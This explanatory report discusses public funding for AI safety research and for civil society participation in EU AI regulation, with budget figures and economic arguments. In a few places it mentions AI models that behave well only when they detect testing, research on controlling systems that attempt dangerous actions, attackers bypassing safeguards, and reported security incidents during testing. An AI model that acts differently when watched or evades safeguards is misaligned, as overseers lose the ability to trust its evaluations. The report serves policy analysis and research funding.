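# Public funding for AI safety research and for civil society participation in AI regulation

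## What is being proposed?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) hold most of the technical knowledge about what their systems can do and how they might fail. They also make much of the argument that lawmakers hear when writing AI rules. Two proposals respond to this situation. One would have governments pay for much more AI safety research, so that more people outside the companies can study the risks. The other would have governments pay consumer groups, trade unions, rights organisations and similar bodies to take part in making and applying AI rules, since many of them cannot afford the staff to do so. This is called participation funding. "Public funding" here means money from taxes, compulsory levies or public bodies.

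One project awarded a public grant in early 2026 studies AI models that notice when someone is testing them. The ELLIS Institute (2026), a research centre in Tübingen, Germany, announced that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology would pay five of the institute's researchers to work on the project full time for two years. Test results are of little use if a model behaves well during testing but differently once people rely on it. The team plans to release its datasets, measuring tools and code for anyone to use. The grant is part of the Alignment Project, a British programme that also funds researchers at Stanford, Yale and MIT.

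For participation funding, the nearest example is a consumer expert on a standards committee. ANEC represents consumers when European bodies write technical standards, and it recruited an expert to sit on the committee that drafts standards for the EU's AI law. Chiara Giovannini and Liz Coll of ANEC described the work in the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*. The committee had over 100 participants, most of them from industry. ANEC could join the discussion but could not vote. The fund that paid for the expert pools money from private foundations, so the case illustrates the job better than it illustrates the public money. (ANEC as an organisation does receive support from the EU and the EFTA countries, according to ANEC's *AI Trustworthiness* (2025).)

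### Safety research and alignment research

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes testing, security and alignment, though funders define its scope differently. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as intended. Much of the British work goes through the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI and funds research. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025.

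The AI Security Institute (AISI) asked applicants for alignment grants to tackle either of two problems set out in its *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Many researchers would call the first problem "control" and only the second "alignment". AISI's own home page also lists the two separately, although its alignment grants cover both.

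The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* includes projects on how models are trained and what they remember. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions today's optimisers will reach. Their alternative optimiser follows a known probability distribution, and they want to find out whether that predictability lets them steer training towards aligned solutions. The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT study "memory design", in which an AI system's makers choose what it remembers and what it forgets. These choices may affect how it behaves.

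Much safety research addresses problems other than whether a model follows its makers' intentions. Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far openly available models trail the best closed ones in cyber capabilities, and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Grants* page covers work on attackers who bypass a model's safeguards, and on AI failures that could disrupt financial markets, healthcare or energy grids. One early grant, described in the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, went to the engineer Adel Bibi for a project on the safety of AI agents in computer operating systems.

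A state can pay for such work through several channels:

- An in-house institute employs its own researchers; AISI has over 100 technical staff, and the government promised it a further £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.
- Grants pay outside researchers for projects they propose; the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million for 2025, and no similar programme is likely in 2026.
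- Mission programmes start from a technical goal that an agency picks, and the agency pays several teams to pursue it; Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency works in this way.
- Shared computing power lets researchers run experiments too large for a university budget; Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported £5 million in cloud credits for the Alignment Project.

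Funding often combines public and private money. Those cloud credits were for Amazon's service. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million available to the Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

### Who counts as civil society

Civil society groups are organisations independent of government and business that speak for the public or part of it. Consumer associations, disability organisations and human rights groups clearly fit this definition. People disagree about which other groups count, so whoever hands out participation funding has to decide who may apply.

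*AI Governance* (2025), by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, has one of the wider definitions of civil society, which includes trade unions, social movements, academics and whistleblowers. The EU's AI Act uses the term more narrowly, listing "civil society" and "academia" separately in its provision for an advisory forum. Trade unions are a mixed case because they speak for workers, who are a large part of the public, but also bargain with employers and have an economic stake of their own. In the EU's AI standards committee, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) nonetheless counts as one of three organisations representing civil society, alongside ANEC and an environmental coalition.

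Think tanks are harder to classify. Renaissance Numérique, itself a think tank, brings together academics, non-governmental organisations and businesses, and Google and Microsoft staff took part in the discussions behind its report on empowering civil society. Organisations that take company money are hard to classify for the same reason. A Stanford database lists 130 non-commercial organisations working on "safe", "responsible", "trustworthy" or "ethical" AI, and Google, Microsoft and IBM are among their most common funders. EU law already has at least one test of independence that could be used. Under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, an organisation must show that it is independent of every platform provider before its reports of illegal content get priority.

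People also disagree about whose interests a group serves. Renaissance Numérique identifies 21 organisations in the Stanford database that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, or longtermism, which gives priority to improving the far future. It regards their focus on distant risks as a threat to work on present harms such as discrimination. Yet its examples of civil society acting together include a set of principles coordinated by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and that critics class as longtermist.

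### One rule, from draft law to enforcement

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. One of its requirements is that a company selling a high-risk AI system, such as one for screening job applicants, must have a quality management system, which consists of documented procedures for managing risk, keeping records and validating the product.

Outside groups have the widest choice of methods while politicians are still deciding what the problem is. They can publish research, hold events, brief journalists and meet members of parliament. In November 2021, seven months after the European Commission proposed the Act, 123 organisations signed a joint statement on what it should achieve. Groups can also answer formal consultations, which takes fewer resources than most other forms of participation. But Renaissance Numérique points out that the questionnaires can run to dozens of pages and require legal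 and technical knowledge, and that institutions rarely tell respondents what became of their answers.

The work also continues after the law passes. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026. The text from the Council of the EU (2026) records a March opinion from the European Economic and Social Committee, whose members include employers, unions and other civil society groups, followed by the Parliament's position and the Council's decision in June. A group that had won a clause two years earlier had to be ready to defend it within months.

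Guidance fills in some of what the law leaves open. The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and therefore on who needs a quality management system. Civil society groups can usually contribute through another consultation. The questions at this stage are narrow, and a group without both good lawyers and engineers will struggle to answer them.

Most of the detail comes from technical standards. BSI, the British standards body, explains that the Act requires a quality management system but doesn't set out a detailed standard for one. The Commission therefore asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write it. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, dates from June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission made its request in May 2023,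 before the Act became law, and the draft standard, EN 18286, was open for public enquiry from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard published in support of the Act.

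A published standard has no special legal force until the European Commission has checked it against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a step the Commission describes in its guide to AI standards. The citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October 2026, making it a harmonised standard. A company that follows it is now presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers.

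ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* describes several ways for an outside group to join this process. It can join its country's standards body and ask for a place in the national delegation. This is the way to influence the vote, since the national bodies take the final decisions. It can work through ANEC, or seek partner or liaison status, which brings access to drafts and meetings but no vote. Smith counts 17 organisations with such status in JTC 21. It can also join a different standards organisation whose drafts might inspire the European ones, though this gives it indirect influence at best.

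All of this takes a lot of time, and ANEC warns that many groups will have to contract a specialist. It suggests they seek funding from national ministries, private foundations and StandICT, an EU programme. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page lists one of the programme's fellows as convenor for EN 18286, so some EU support already reaches people who write AI standards, though they may not represent civil society. The number of documents adds to the workload. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, reports that JTC 21 has published 18 documents and is preparing another 35.

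Commenting in the public enquiry is a cheap way for civil society groups to influence a standard. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains that anyone in a participating country may comment without belonging to the standards body. In late 2025 ANEC trained civil society groups for this stage and prepared a checklist on fundamental rights. But CEN and CENELEC had just decided, in order to speed up late AI standards, that they could skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. In that case, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version. A group that wants to be sure of influencing the first version therefore needs someone taking part in the drafting before the enquiry opens, which costs more.

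Enforcement is the last stage, and for this rule it is still mostly to come. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. National authorities will then check whether companies comply, and anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to them. A persuasive complaint needs evidence, which can take months of technical investigation to gather. AI Forensics and Amnesty International published such an investigation of TikTok's recommendation system in November 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act three months later. Groups can also go to court or comment on the procedures, as the Future of Life Institute did in April 2026 with its feedback on draft rules for evaluations and enforcement proceedings.

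### Where the ideas came from

The best-known early call for public funding of AI safety research is in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. That request drew the most attention, but they also called for new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm and "robust public funding for technical AI safety research". Three weeks later, the institute turned this list into a policy brief, *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), with research funding as the sixth of seven recommendations. Others have since made the case on security grounds. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, wants the US government to set priorities for research on AI assurance and security, and to draw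 on universities and companies to carry it out.

Participation funding is older than AI policy. Some electricity and telephone regulators have long paid consumer groups to argue before them. The idea entered the AI debate largely through standard-setting. In *Inclusive AI governance*, Galvagna (2023) argued that EU lawmakers were relying on standards bodies that seemed to lack the expertise and legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. Someone later complained to the European Ombudsman, who handles grievances against EU institutions, that "a few large companies" dominated AI standard-setting, and asked for disclosure and balanced membership. Renaissance Numérique also asked for dedicated funds for civil society and a share of the budgets of working groups and committees.

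People can support one of these things without the other. The pause letter's list does not include funding for participation. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), some of the letter's sharpest critics, argued that its concern with future "digital minds" distracted from exploited workers and concentrated power, and that the companies building AI tools should be responsible for making them safe. They agreed with one line of the letter, that unelected tech leaders must not make decisions about AI, but they did not want to leave those decisions to academics either, whom they called "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". They wanted a say for migrants facing automated border controls, gig workers, artists and people who filter AI outputs for a living. They did not specify who would pay for these people's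 time.

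## Why would public money be needed?

The economic case for publicly funded research starts from the fact that once someone has found something out, others can use it at almost no extra cost. Suppose a study of how attackers get past a model's safeguards costs 100 and is worth 20 to each of ten AI companies. Its total value is 200, twice its cost. But a company that paid for it alone would lose 80, so none of them would.

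The companies could split the cost. If each paid 10, each would come out 10 ahead. But a company does better still if it lets the others pay and reads the results once they are published. It gets the full 20 without paying, and the remaining nine still gain by paying about 11 each. If more than five companies try this, the study would cost the rest more than it is worth to them, and nobody gets it. Economists call this free riding. They call the study a public good, because it benefits people whether or not they paid for it.

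Selling the results is also difficult, as the economist Arrow (1962) explains in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*. Buyers can't tell what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it. The first buyer can also copy it and pass it on. Patents help with some inventions, but Arrow thought no workable patent law could cover every use of an idea. For example, if tests show that one metal resists heat, the next researcher will use that result when deciding which related metals to try, and should in principle pay for it. Even when the owner can sell the results, the price excludes some who would benefit. If a study sells for 15 per copy, a small company that would gain only 5 from it won't buy it, although another copy would cost almost nothing to provide.

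Arrow added that research is risky, and that insurance against failure would weaken the incentive to succeed. For all these reasons he expected private companies to invest too little in research, especially basic research, which is mostly useful to other researchers. He proposed that the state, or another body that doesn't have to make a profit, fund research, which leaves room for charities too. Richard Nelson had made a similar case in 1959. Looking back in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Research"*, he thought most of it had held up, but he corrected one point. People do patent some results of basic research, and this has caused problems of its own.

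### Which safety research fits the argument?

AI companies have good reasons to pay for some safety work. A business customer will drop a model that invents figures or leaks client data, and a developer that fixes such faults can keep its method secret and sell a better product. In *The Economics of Invention*, a survey of the literature, Nelson (1959) stressed how strongly expected profit drives invention. In the example above, if one company alone stood to gain 120 from the study, it would pay for the study itself. The argument for public money is therefore weak where customers notice a fault and can switch suppliers.

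The case for public money is stronger when the harm falls on people who aren't customers. Suppose the study is worth only 5 to each of the ten companies but 150 to the public, perhaps because it would help prevent AI trading systems from setting off a market crash. The total value is still 200, but the companies would turn the study down even if they shared the cost, since together they would pay 100 and gain 50. An industry research club could end free riding among its members and still have no reason to fund it. Liability law helps, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. But courts can't collect more than a company owns, and a victim first has to show whose system did the harm.

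A company also has less reason to look for results that would delay its own products. If its researchers find that a new model behaves well only when it detects a test, the company may have to hold the model back while rivals sell theirs. Arrow showed a related effect: a monopolist gains less from an invention than an inventor selling to a competitive industry would, because the monopolist has to subtract the profits it already makes. The same subtraction applies to a safety finding that would take a profitable model off the market, so the finding may have negative value to the company even when others would benefit from it. A company does have reason to learn of a fault before it causes an accident, especially if the accident would come soon and people could easily trace it to the company. That incentive is much weaker when the harm is slow or could have come from any of several systems.

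Tests of a company's own claims raise a different problem, because the company decides which tests to run and which results to publish. Outsiders therefore have less reason to trust a good result than if it came from someone with nothing to sell. Spending more private money on the same tests wouldn't fix this. Hiring an outside tester helps, but a tester who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Public money can pay for a tester who doesn't need the company's contracts, although that tester will still need access to the model, which the company can refuse unless the law requires it.

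It is hard to tell from any of this how much money is missing. Arrow thought a government could at best estimate the returns on past research and adjust its spending accordingly, and he called the difficulties of even that "formidable". The returns are harder still to estimate for research meant to prevent rare disasters, because much of the benefit is disasters that don't happen.

### The case against public funding

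One argument against publicly funding safety research is that private incentives are enough. The leading AI developers are few and large, and an accident at one could bring tighter rules and nervous customers for all of them, so each has a stake in the others' safety. They also own the models and much of the computing power that the research needs, and they contribute to shared work, as OpenAI did with the Alignment Project. If the companies would have paid for the research anyway, public grants only save them money.

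The small number of companies matters because small groups may voluntarily provide some of a public good, as the economist Olson (1965) accepted in *The Logic of Collective Action*. But he expected them to provide less than would be best for the group as a whole, with the larger members carrying more than their share of the cost. The amount that is best for the companies as a group can still be far too little for everyone else, as in the market crash example. OpenAI's contribution shows that companies will pay something for shared research, but not how much they would pay if governments paid nothing.

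Others object that governments choose badly, and Arrow took this seriously. In the military research of his day, the government typically paid a contractor's costs plus a fixed fee, whatever the result. He cited C. J. Hitch, a colleague at the RAND Corporation, who argued that governments avoid risky projects and centralise decisions too much. Hitch gave an example in a comment printed after Arrow's paper. Before the Second World War, American aircraft companies built prototypes at their own expense, and the Army Air Corps gave the winner a production contract. Later the Air Force chose between designs on paper, and tended to favour those with the most optimistic estimates. Research grants share this weakness, because the funder also chooses between proposals. Arrow replied that a contractor's record affects its chances of winning the next contract, and that governments could try many more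 kinds of contract, including ones with individual researchers. The record of public research spending is better evidence on this question than theory.

Critics also question the motives of those who ask for public money. The Cato Institute (2020), a libertarian think tank in Washington, traces peacetime science funding in America to Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's wartime research. Bush feared that peace would break up the corps of scientists he had recruited, and in 1945 he urged the government to keep funding research. The economist Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, remarked that "the education industry" had a "masterful skill in obtaining public funds". AI safety researchers would also gain from larger grants, which is a reason to be careful with their estimates of how much the field needs. It isn't a reason to reject Arrow's logic, since a study that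 costs 100 and is worth 200 is worth doing even if the person who says so hopes to carry it out.

The objection most specific to AI is that safety research can also make AI more capable. The Stanford project on optimisers may be an example, because a more predictable way of training models might also help companies build stronger ones, and publication would give it to every company for free. The public would then have paid for product development and perhaps for a faster race to build more capable AI. A funder can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by favouring work with little commercial value, which companies are also least likely to fund themselves. Nelson's retrospective describes the range of inventions that basic research makes possible as unpredictable and often large, which is part of his case for keeping the results public. It also means that nobody can promise in advance that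 a safety result will be useful only for safety.

### Why the larger interest can have the weaker lobby

The argument for participation funding is that people who each have little at stake rarely organise, even when their combined stake is large. A rule might cost five companies $100 million each and save 100 million people $10 each. The companies would lose $500 million and the public would gain $1 billion, so on these figures the rule is worth having. But each company could sensibly spend millions of dollars to stop it, while hardly anyone will spend an afternoon reading a draft law to save $10. If each company spent $1 million, 1 percent of its potential loss, the public could match the total with 5 cents per person, but collecting 5 cents from each of 100 million people would cost far more than it raised.

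Even if collection were free, most people would have no selfish reason to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that if there is too little of the good, one person's payment won't make it enough, and if there is enough, that person can have it without paying. Olson concluded that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not act on their common interest, even if they all agree on what it is, unless the group can force them to contribute or offer them a separate benefit in return. He thought most trade unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. Participation funding also makes contributions compulsory, by collecting everyone's 5 cents through taxes or a levy.

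Olson's conclusion doesn't hold for every group. Ostrom recalls in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* that it became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but people do contribute to civil society groups. Olson concentrated on groups with economic aims and wrote that his theory was "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic and religious ones. Many organisations that work on AI are closer to those, because their supporters give to a cause and expect nothing back. His theory therefore explains why people with $10 at stake don't form a lobby better than it explains the budget of a human rights organisation. The problem for a human rights organisation is more likely to be that donors care about some subjects and not others. A campaign against facial recognition can attract gifts more easily than two years of committee work on quality management.

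Stigler used a similar imbalance to explain regulation. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Voters decide rarely, and on everything at once, so they have little reason to study any single policy. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries earns little thanks from the public and can expect all ten to back an opponent. The idea of regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it regulates, owes much to this argument, although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used that phrase in his article.

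Stigler's evidence included the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where the railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less of a threat from trucks, and where the roads were better. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler also examined when states began to license occupations such as barbering, but he found only modest support for his theory there and called the results "not robust".

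Stigler expected every industry with enough political power to try to control the entry of new rivals. A large AI developer might therefore welcome an expensive safety requirement that smaller competitors can't afford. The requirement could still be a good one, but the industry's support would be poor evidence either way, so a lawmaker would need to ask someone other than the large developers.

ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) concludes that regulation is worse than the problem it addresses in some cases but not in all. Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes a counterexample to Stigler's theory, American environmental enforcement in the 1980s. Early in the Reagan administration, enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act fell to 27 percent of their 1977 peak. A public backlash followed, and by 1984 enforcement was 30 percent above the 1977 level.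 A large, scattered public can evidently win when it is angry enough. But Stigler's argument is most plausible for clauses and test procedures that never make the news, and much of AI rule-making consists of these.

### Adding a third player

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to protect regulators from capture without making them hostile to firms. They start from a game between a regulator and a polluting firm, with numbers from John Scholz's work. The firm can cooperate with the aim of the rules or evade them. The regulator can be flexible about technical breaches or enforce every rule strictly.

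| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons of pollution removed; firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed; firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed; firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed; firm pays $3 million |

Whatever the other side does, the firm saves $1 million by evading and the regulator removes 25 more tons by being strict. If each side follows its own interest, they remove 75 tons for $3 million, although they could have removed 100 tons for $2 million by cooperating. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory.

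A regulator that deals with the same firm repeatedly can discourage evasion by playing "tit for tat". It is flexible while the firm cooperates, strict after the firm evades, and flexible again once the firm resumes cooperating. A firm that evades for one year saves $1 million. Even if it then cooperates, it faces a year of strict enforcement, which costs it $4 million instead of $2 million. Evasion is therefore worthwhile only if the firm cares little about next year's costs.

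But the conditions that make cooperation easier also make capture easier. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies were more cooperative when they regulated few companies, dealt with a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and recruited many inspectors from the industry. These conditions help build trust, but they also give a firm time to win its regulator over. A regulator of the most advanced AI would probably meet most of them. It would deal with a handful of developers, and many of the people qualified to inspect them would have worked for one.

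Ayres and Braithwaite describe capture as a change in what the regulator cares about. They give the firm's interests a weight, α, in the regulator's own view of each outcome:

perceived payoff = α × firm's payoff + (1 − α) × regulator's original payoff

Suppose that each side scores 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one side cooperates, it scores 1 and the other scores 4. A regulator that counts only its own score gets 1 by going easy on an evading firm and 2 by being strict, so it prefers to be strict. If α is one half, it counts the firm's score equally with its own, so going easy is worth 2.5 (the average of 1 and 4) while being strict is still worth 2. With these scores, the regulator prefers to go easy whenever α is above one third.

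Some sympathy for a firm is useful because it makes the regulator less tempted to pile on new demands after the firm has cooperated. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore regard some regulatory capture as desirable. They want regulators to be reasonable with cooperative firms but still willing to punish evasion, and they doubt that a regulator dealing only with the industry will do both.

Their solution, "tripartism", gives a public interest group three powers. It gets all the information the regulator has, takes part in the negotiations with the firm, and can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. If the regulator ignores an evasion, the group will know and can go to court itself. The firm therefore has to win over the group as well as the regulator. If there were three such groups, and each cost as much to lobby as the regulator, the firm would have to spend four times as much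 for the same favour. The favour is worth no more to the firm than before, so at some point it would cost more than it is worth.

Civil society groups have limited powers under the EU's AI Act. The consumer group ANEC has no vote on the standards committee, and a group that suspects a breach can complain to an authority but can't see what the authority knows. Legal powers alone would not be enough. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that tripartism, which gives public interest groups a role in regulation alongside the state and industry, would fail where the weaker side had no power base and no information, and they wanted the state to pay for technical consultants and lawyers. In their plan for nursing homes, elected councils of residents would negotiate with inspectors and owners with the help of publicly funded lawyers. Publicly funded safety research could provide part of this support for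 AI by giving groups in negotiations some evidence that didn't come from the companies.

A company could capture the group too, by offering its leaders money, jobs or flattering access. Adding a second group to watch the first wouldn't solve this, because a company could capture that one as well. Ayres and Braithwaite answer with an idea from economics, the contestable market, in which a company with few competitors keeps its prices low because high prices would attract new ones. Groups should likewise have to compete for the role, and their leaders should have to compete for election. Members need to see what their representatives agreed to, and the state should be ready to replace a group that has lost its support. Most members will ignore the group's work most of the time, but it is enough if a few read the reports and object when something looks wrong.

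This answer is reasonable where several groups could do the job. It is weaker in AI, where few organisations have the necessary engineers and lawyers, and only three represent civil society in the EU's standards committee. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that real markets rarely fit the theory of contestability, though they are more hopeful about politics. Paying one established group indefinitely could therefore make capture easier. A public funder would have to spend some of the money helping possible challengers learn the subject.

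A group can also be too aggressive. Its leaders may prefer a public fight to a useful agreement because fights attract members and donations. Scholz compared workplace safety enforcement across 34 American states and found it less effective where workers were more involved. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that this was evidence against their idea, because Scholz had measured involvement by the number of complaints, and workers may complain more where enforcement is poor. They also argued that groups fight hardest when they are shut out, because excluded groups can't tell a cooperative firm from a cheating one and have only symbolic victories to show their members. The studies of worker participation they cite found that weakness and apathy were more common problems than aggression.

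*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underrate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to make regulation serve the public better. *Empowering Stakeholders*, an article on the wider movement to give such groups a role in regulation, supports experiments at single facilities where the participants have some interests in common and the representatives answer to the people they speak for. A factory or a nursing home can meet those conditions much more easily than a consumer organisation that speaks for 450 million Europeans, most of whom have never heard of it.

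Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical" and designed it for enforcing rules that lawmakers had already settled. Much of the work on AI is still at the stage of writing rules, and they thought a single group would be too narrow a base for using the idea at that stage. They also doubted that consumer representatives would match industry's technical experts on a committee that writes product standards. But a representative with enough expertise to follow the discussion might make the other members more careful, and can alert people outside the committee if they aren't.

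## How much public money is spent on AI safety research, and how much has been asked for?

The British government has promised its AI Security Institute (AISI) £360 million in two announcements since June 2025. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), got about $10 million for the 2026 financial year. CAISI is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards, and evaluates what new AI models can do and what threats they pose. Some funding requests are much larger, and under the most ambitious, a third of all public spending on AI research would go to safety and ethics.

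These sums are hard to compare. Some cover one year and others five, and some pay for an institute's own staff while others pay for grants to outside researchers. They may also be at different stages of the budget process. In the United States, Congress can authorise a programme, which sets how much it may receive, but the money can't be spent until Congress appropriates it in a separate law. Even then, an agency may not commit all of it in the same year. NIST had $51 million for AI work in 2025 and committed only $38 million, according to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. For 2026 it expected to commit $70 million against a new appropriation of $56 million, presumably by using what was left over.

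### Britain

AISI's £240 million comes from the June 2025 spending review, as the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. British spending reviews set budgets several years ahead, so the money would come to £80 million a year over three years or £60 million a year over four. The same review allocated at least £1 billion to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), but most of ARIA's work is unrelated to AI safety. Its main AI safety programme, Safeguarded AI, has £59 million.

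Ministers promised the other £120 million more recently, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October. They gave it as a single sum, although they gave a yearly figure for another item, £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. The two promises to AISI therefore total £360 million, but this is not a yearly budget. The money also has to cover AISI's work testing new models and helping to develop technical standards, as well as research. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the announcement came after models developed by OpenAI and Anthropic were involved in security incidents during testing, which had put governments under pressure to act.

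The headline figure for that Budget was much bigger. Koopman (2026), in *Budget 2026*, put the funding for AI safety and British technology firms at more than £700 million. AISI's £120 million is about a sixth of that. The Treasury listed three other items under "AI Security":

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million is for surveillance and medical countermeasures
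- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" that will use AI agents to defend computer systems
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure

With AISI's money, these come to £415 million. Whether they count as AI safety research depends on the definition. The biosecurity laboratory could reduce the harm that AI does, because a country that spots outbreaks early is better protected against someone who used AI to design a pathogen. But its scientists will mostly study pathogens, using AI as a tool. Most of the £295 million will not pay for research into whether AI systems behave as intended.

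The laboratory will also get up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice what the government is putting in. Providing credits costs a company less than their list price, especially if it has spare computing power, so the £200 million probably overstates the cost to the two companies.

### The United States

For the 2026 financial year, lawmakers told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, including up to $10 million on CAISI, the centre that tests the most advanced models. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill* quotes the wording. NIST's own figures are slightly higher, at $56 million and $11 million.

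The Trump administration asked for $73 million for NIST's AI work in 2027, including $27 million for CAISI. Of the $16 million increase, about $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, and $5 million for research and published evaluations. NIST would create 34 posts. It expected to publish eight reports on rapid tests of leading models in 2027 instead of four, and twelve instead of five by 2029. NIST budgeted $0.8 million of the increase for grants to outside researchers, compared with $3.7 million for salaries and $3 million for research contracts.

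*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the request for CAISI as $28 million. The extra million is almost certainly an inflation adjustment that the budget submission counts separately.

Many of NIST's stated reasons concern competition. It wanted to speed up the adoption of American AI abroad, analyse Chinese models, and help secure what it called America's "technological and marketplace dominance". It also wanted to test for threats involving cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, which is safety research on almost any definition. The same staff would do both kinds of work, so nobody can tell from the total how much would be spent on safety.

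AI was the only NIST programme that the administration wanted to expand. The administration proposed cutting the agency's budget from $1.85 billion to $854 million, partly by ending one-off projects that members of Congress had requested. Quantum research and biotechnology would each lose about a third of their funding.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. In *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, the committee's chair, Brian Babin, presented it as part of a package to secure American leadership in AI. The bill would authorise $120 million from 2027 to 2032, or $20 million a year, which is less than the administration had requested for 2027.

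The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, thought $20 million was "insufficient" for everything the centre would have to do. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he said nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed, but the committee would have a better idea by the time the bill reached the full House. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. Babin also supported more money, but didn't want the question to hold up the bill.

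The House Science Committee added duties to the bill but left the amount of money unchanged. According to the committee's record of the amendments, members approved by voice vote one amendment that requires CAISI to assess trends in AI systems that do AI research on their own, and another that adds research on explaining how models reach their outputs.

CAISI's funding for 2027 was still undecided in early December 2026. The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December, and the House and Senate still disagreed about science funding, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws generally hold agencies to the previous year's rate, so a new programme has to wait. The House bill would give NIST $1.3 billion, including $275 million for members' own projects. NIST's laboratories would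 get $725 million, slightly less than the president requested. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* includes $1.1 billion for NIST but no separate line for CAISI.

The dispute over the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American university research, may matter more to academics who work on AI safety. The administration wanted to cut the budget from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion. The House settled on $7 billion and the Senate on about $8.8 billion. The difference between the two chambers' figures is about 18 times what Obernolte wanted for CAISI. Only a small part of NSF's money goes to AI safety, but a professor who loses a general computer science grant may well have to drop a safety project along with other work.

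### Other countries

Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Australia announced an institute a year later with A$29.9 million. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, has set aside about $10 million for outside help with evaluations. This excludes the salaries of its own staff, some of whom do similar work.

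Estimates of public spending on AI safety depend on how the funding is labelled. In 2022 Singapore's government put 50 million Singapore dollars into a Digital Trust Centre, which studied privacy and trustworthy technology in general. In 2024 it made the centre the country's AI safety institute. Anyone adding up AI safety budgets would probably now include the 50 million, although the amount had not changed.

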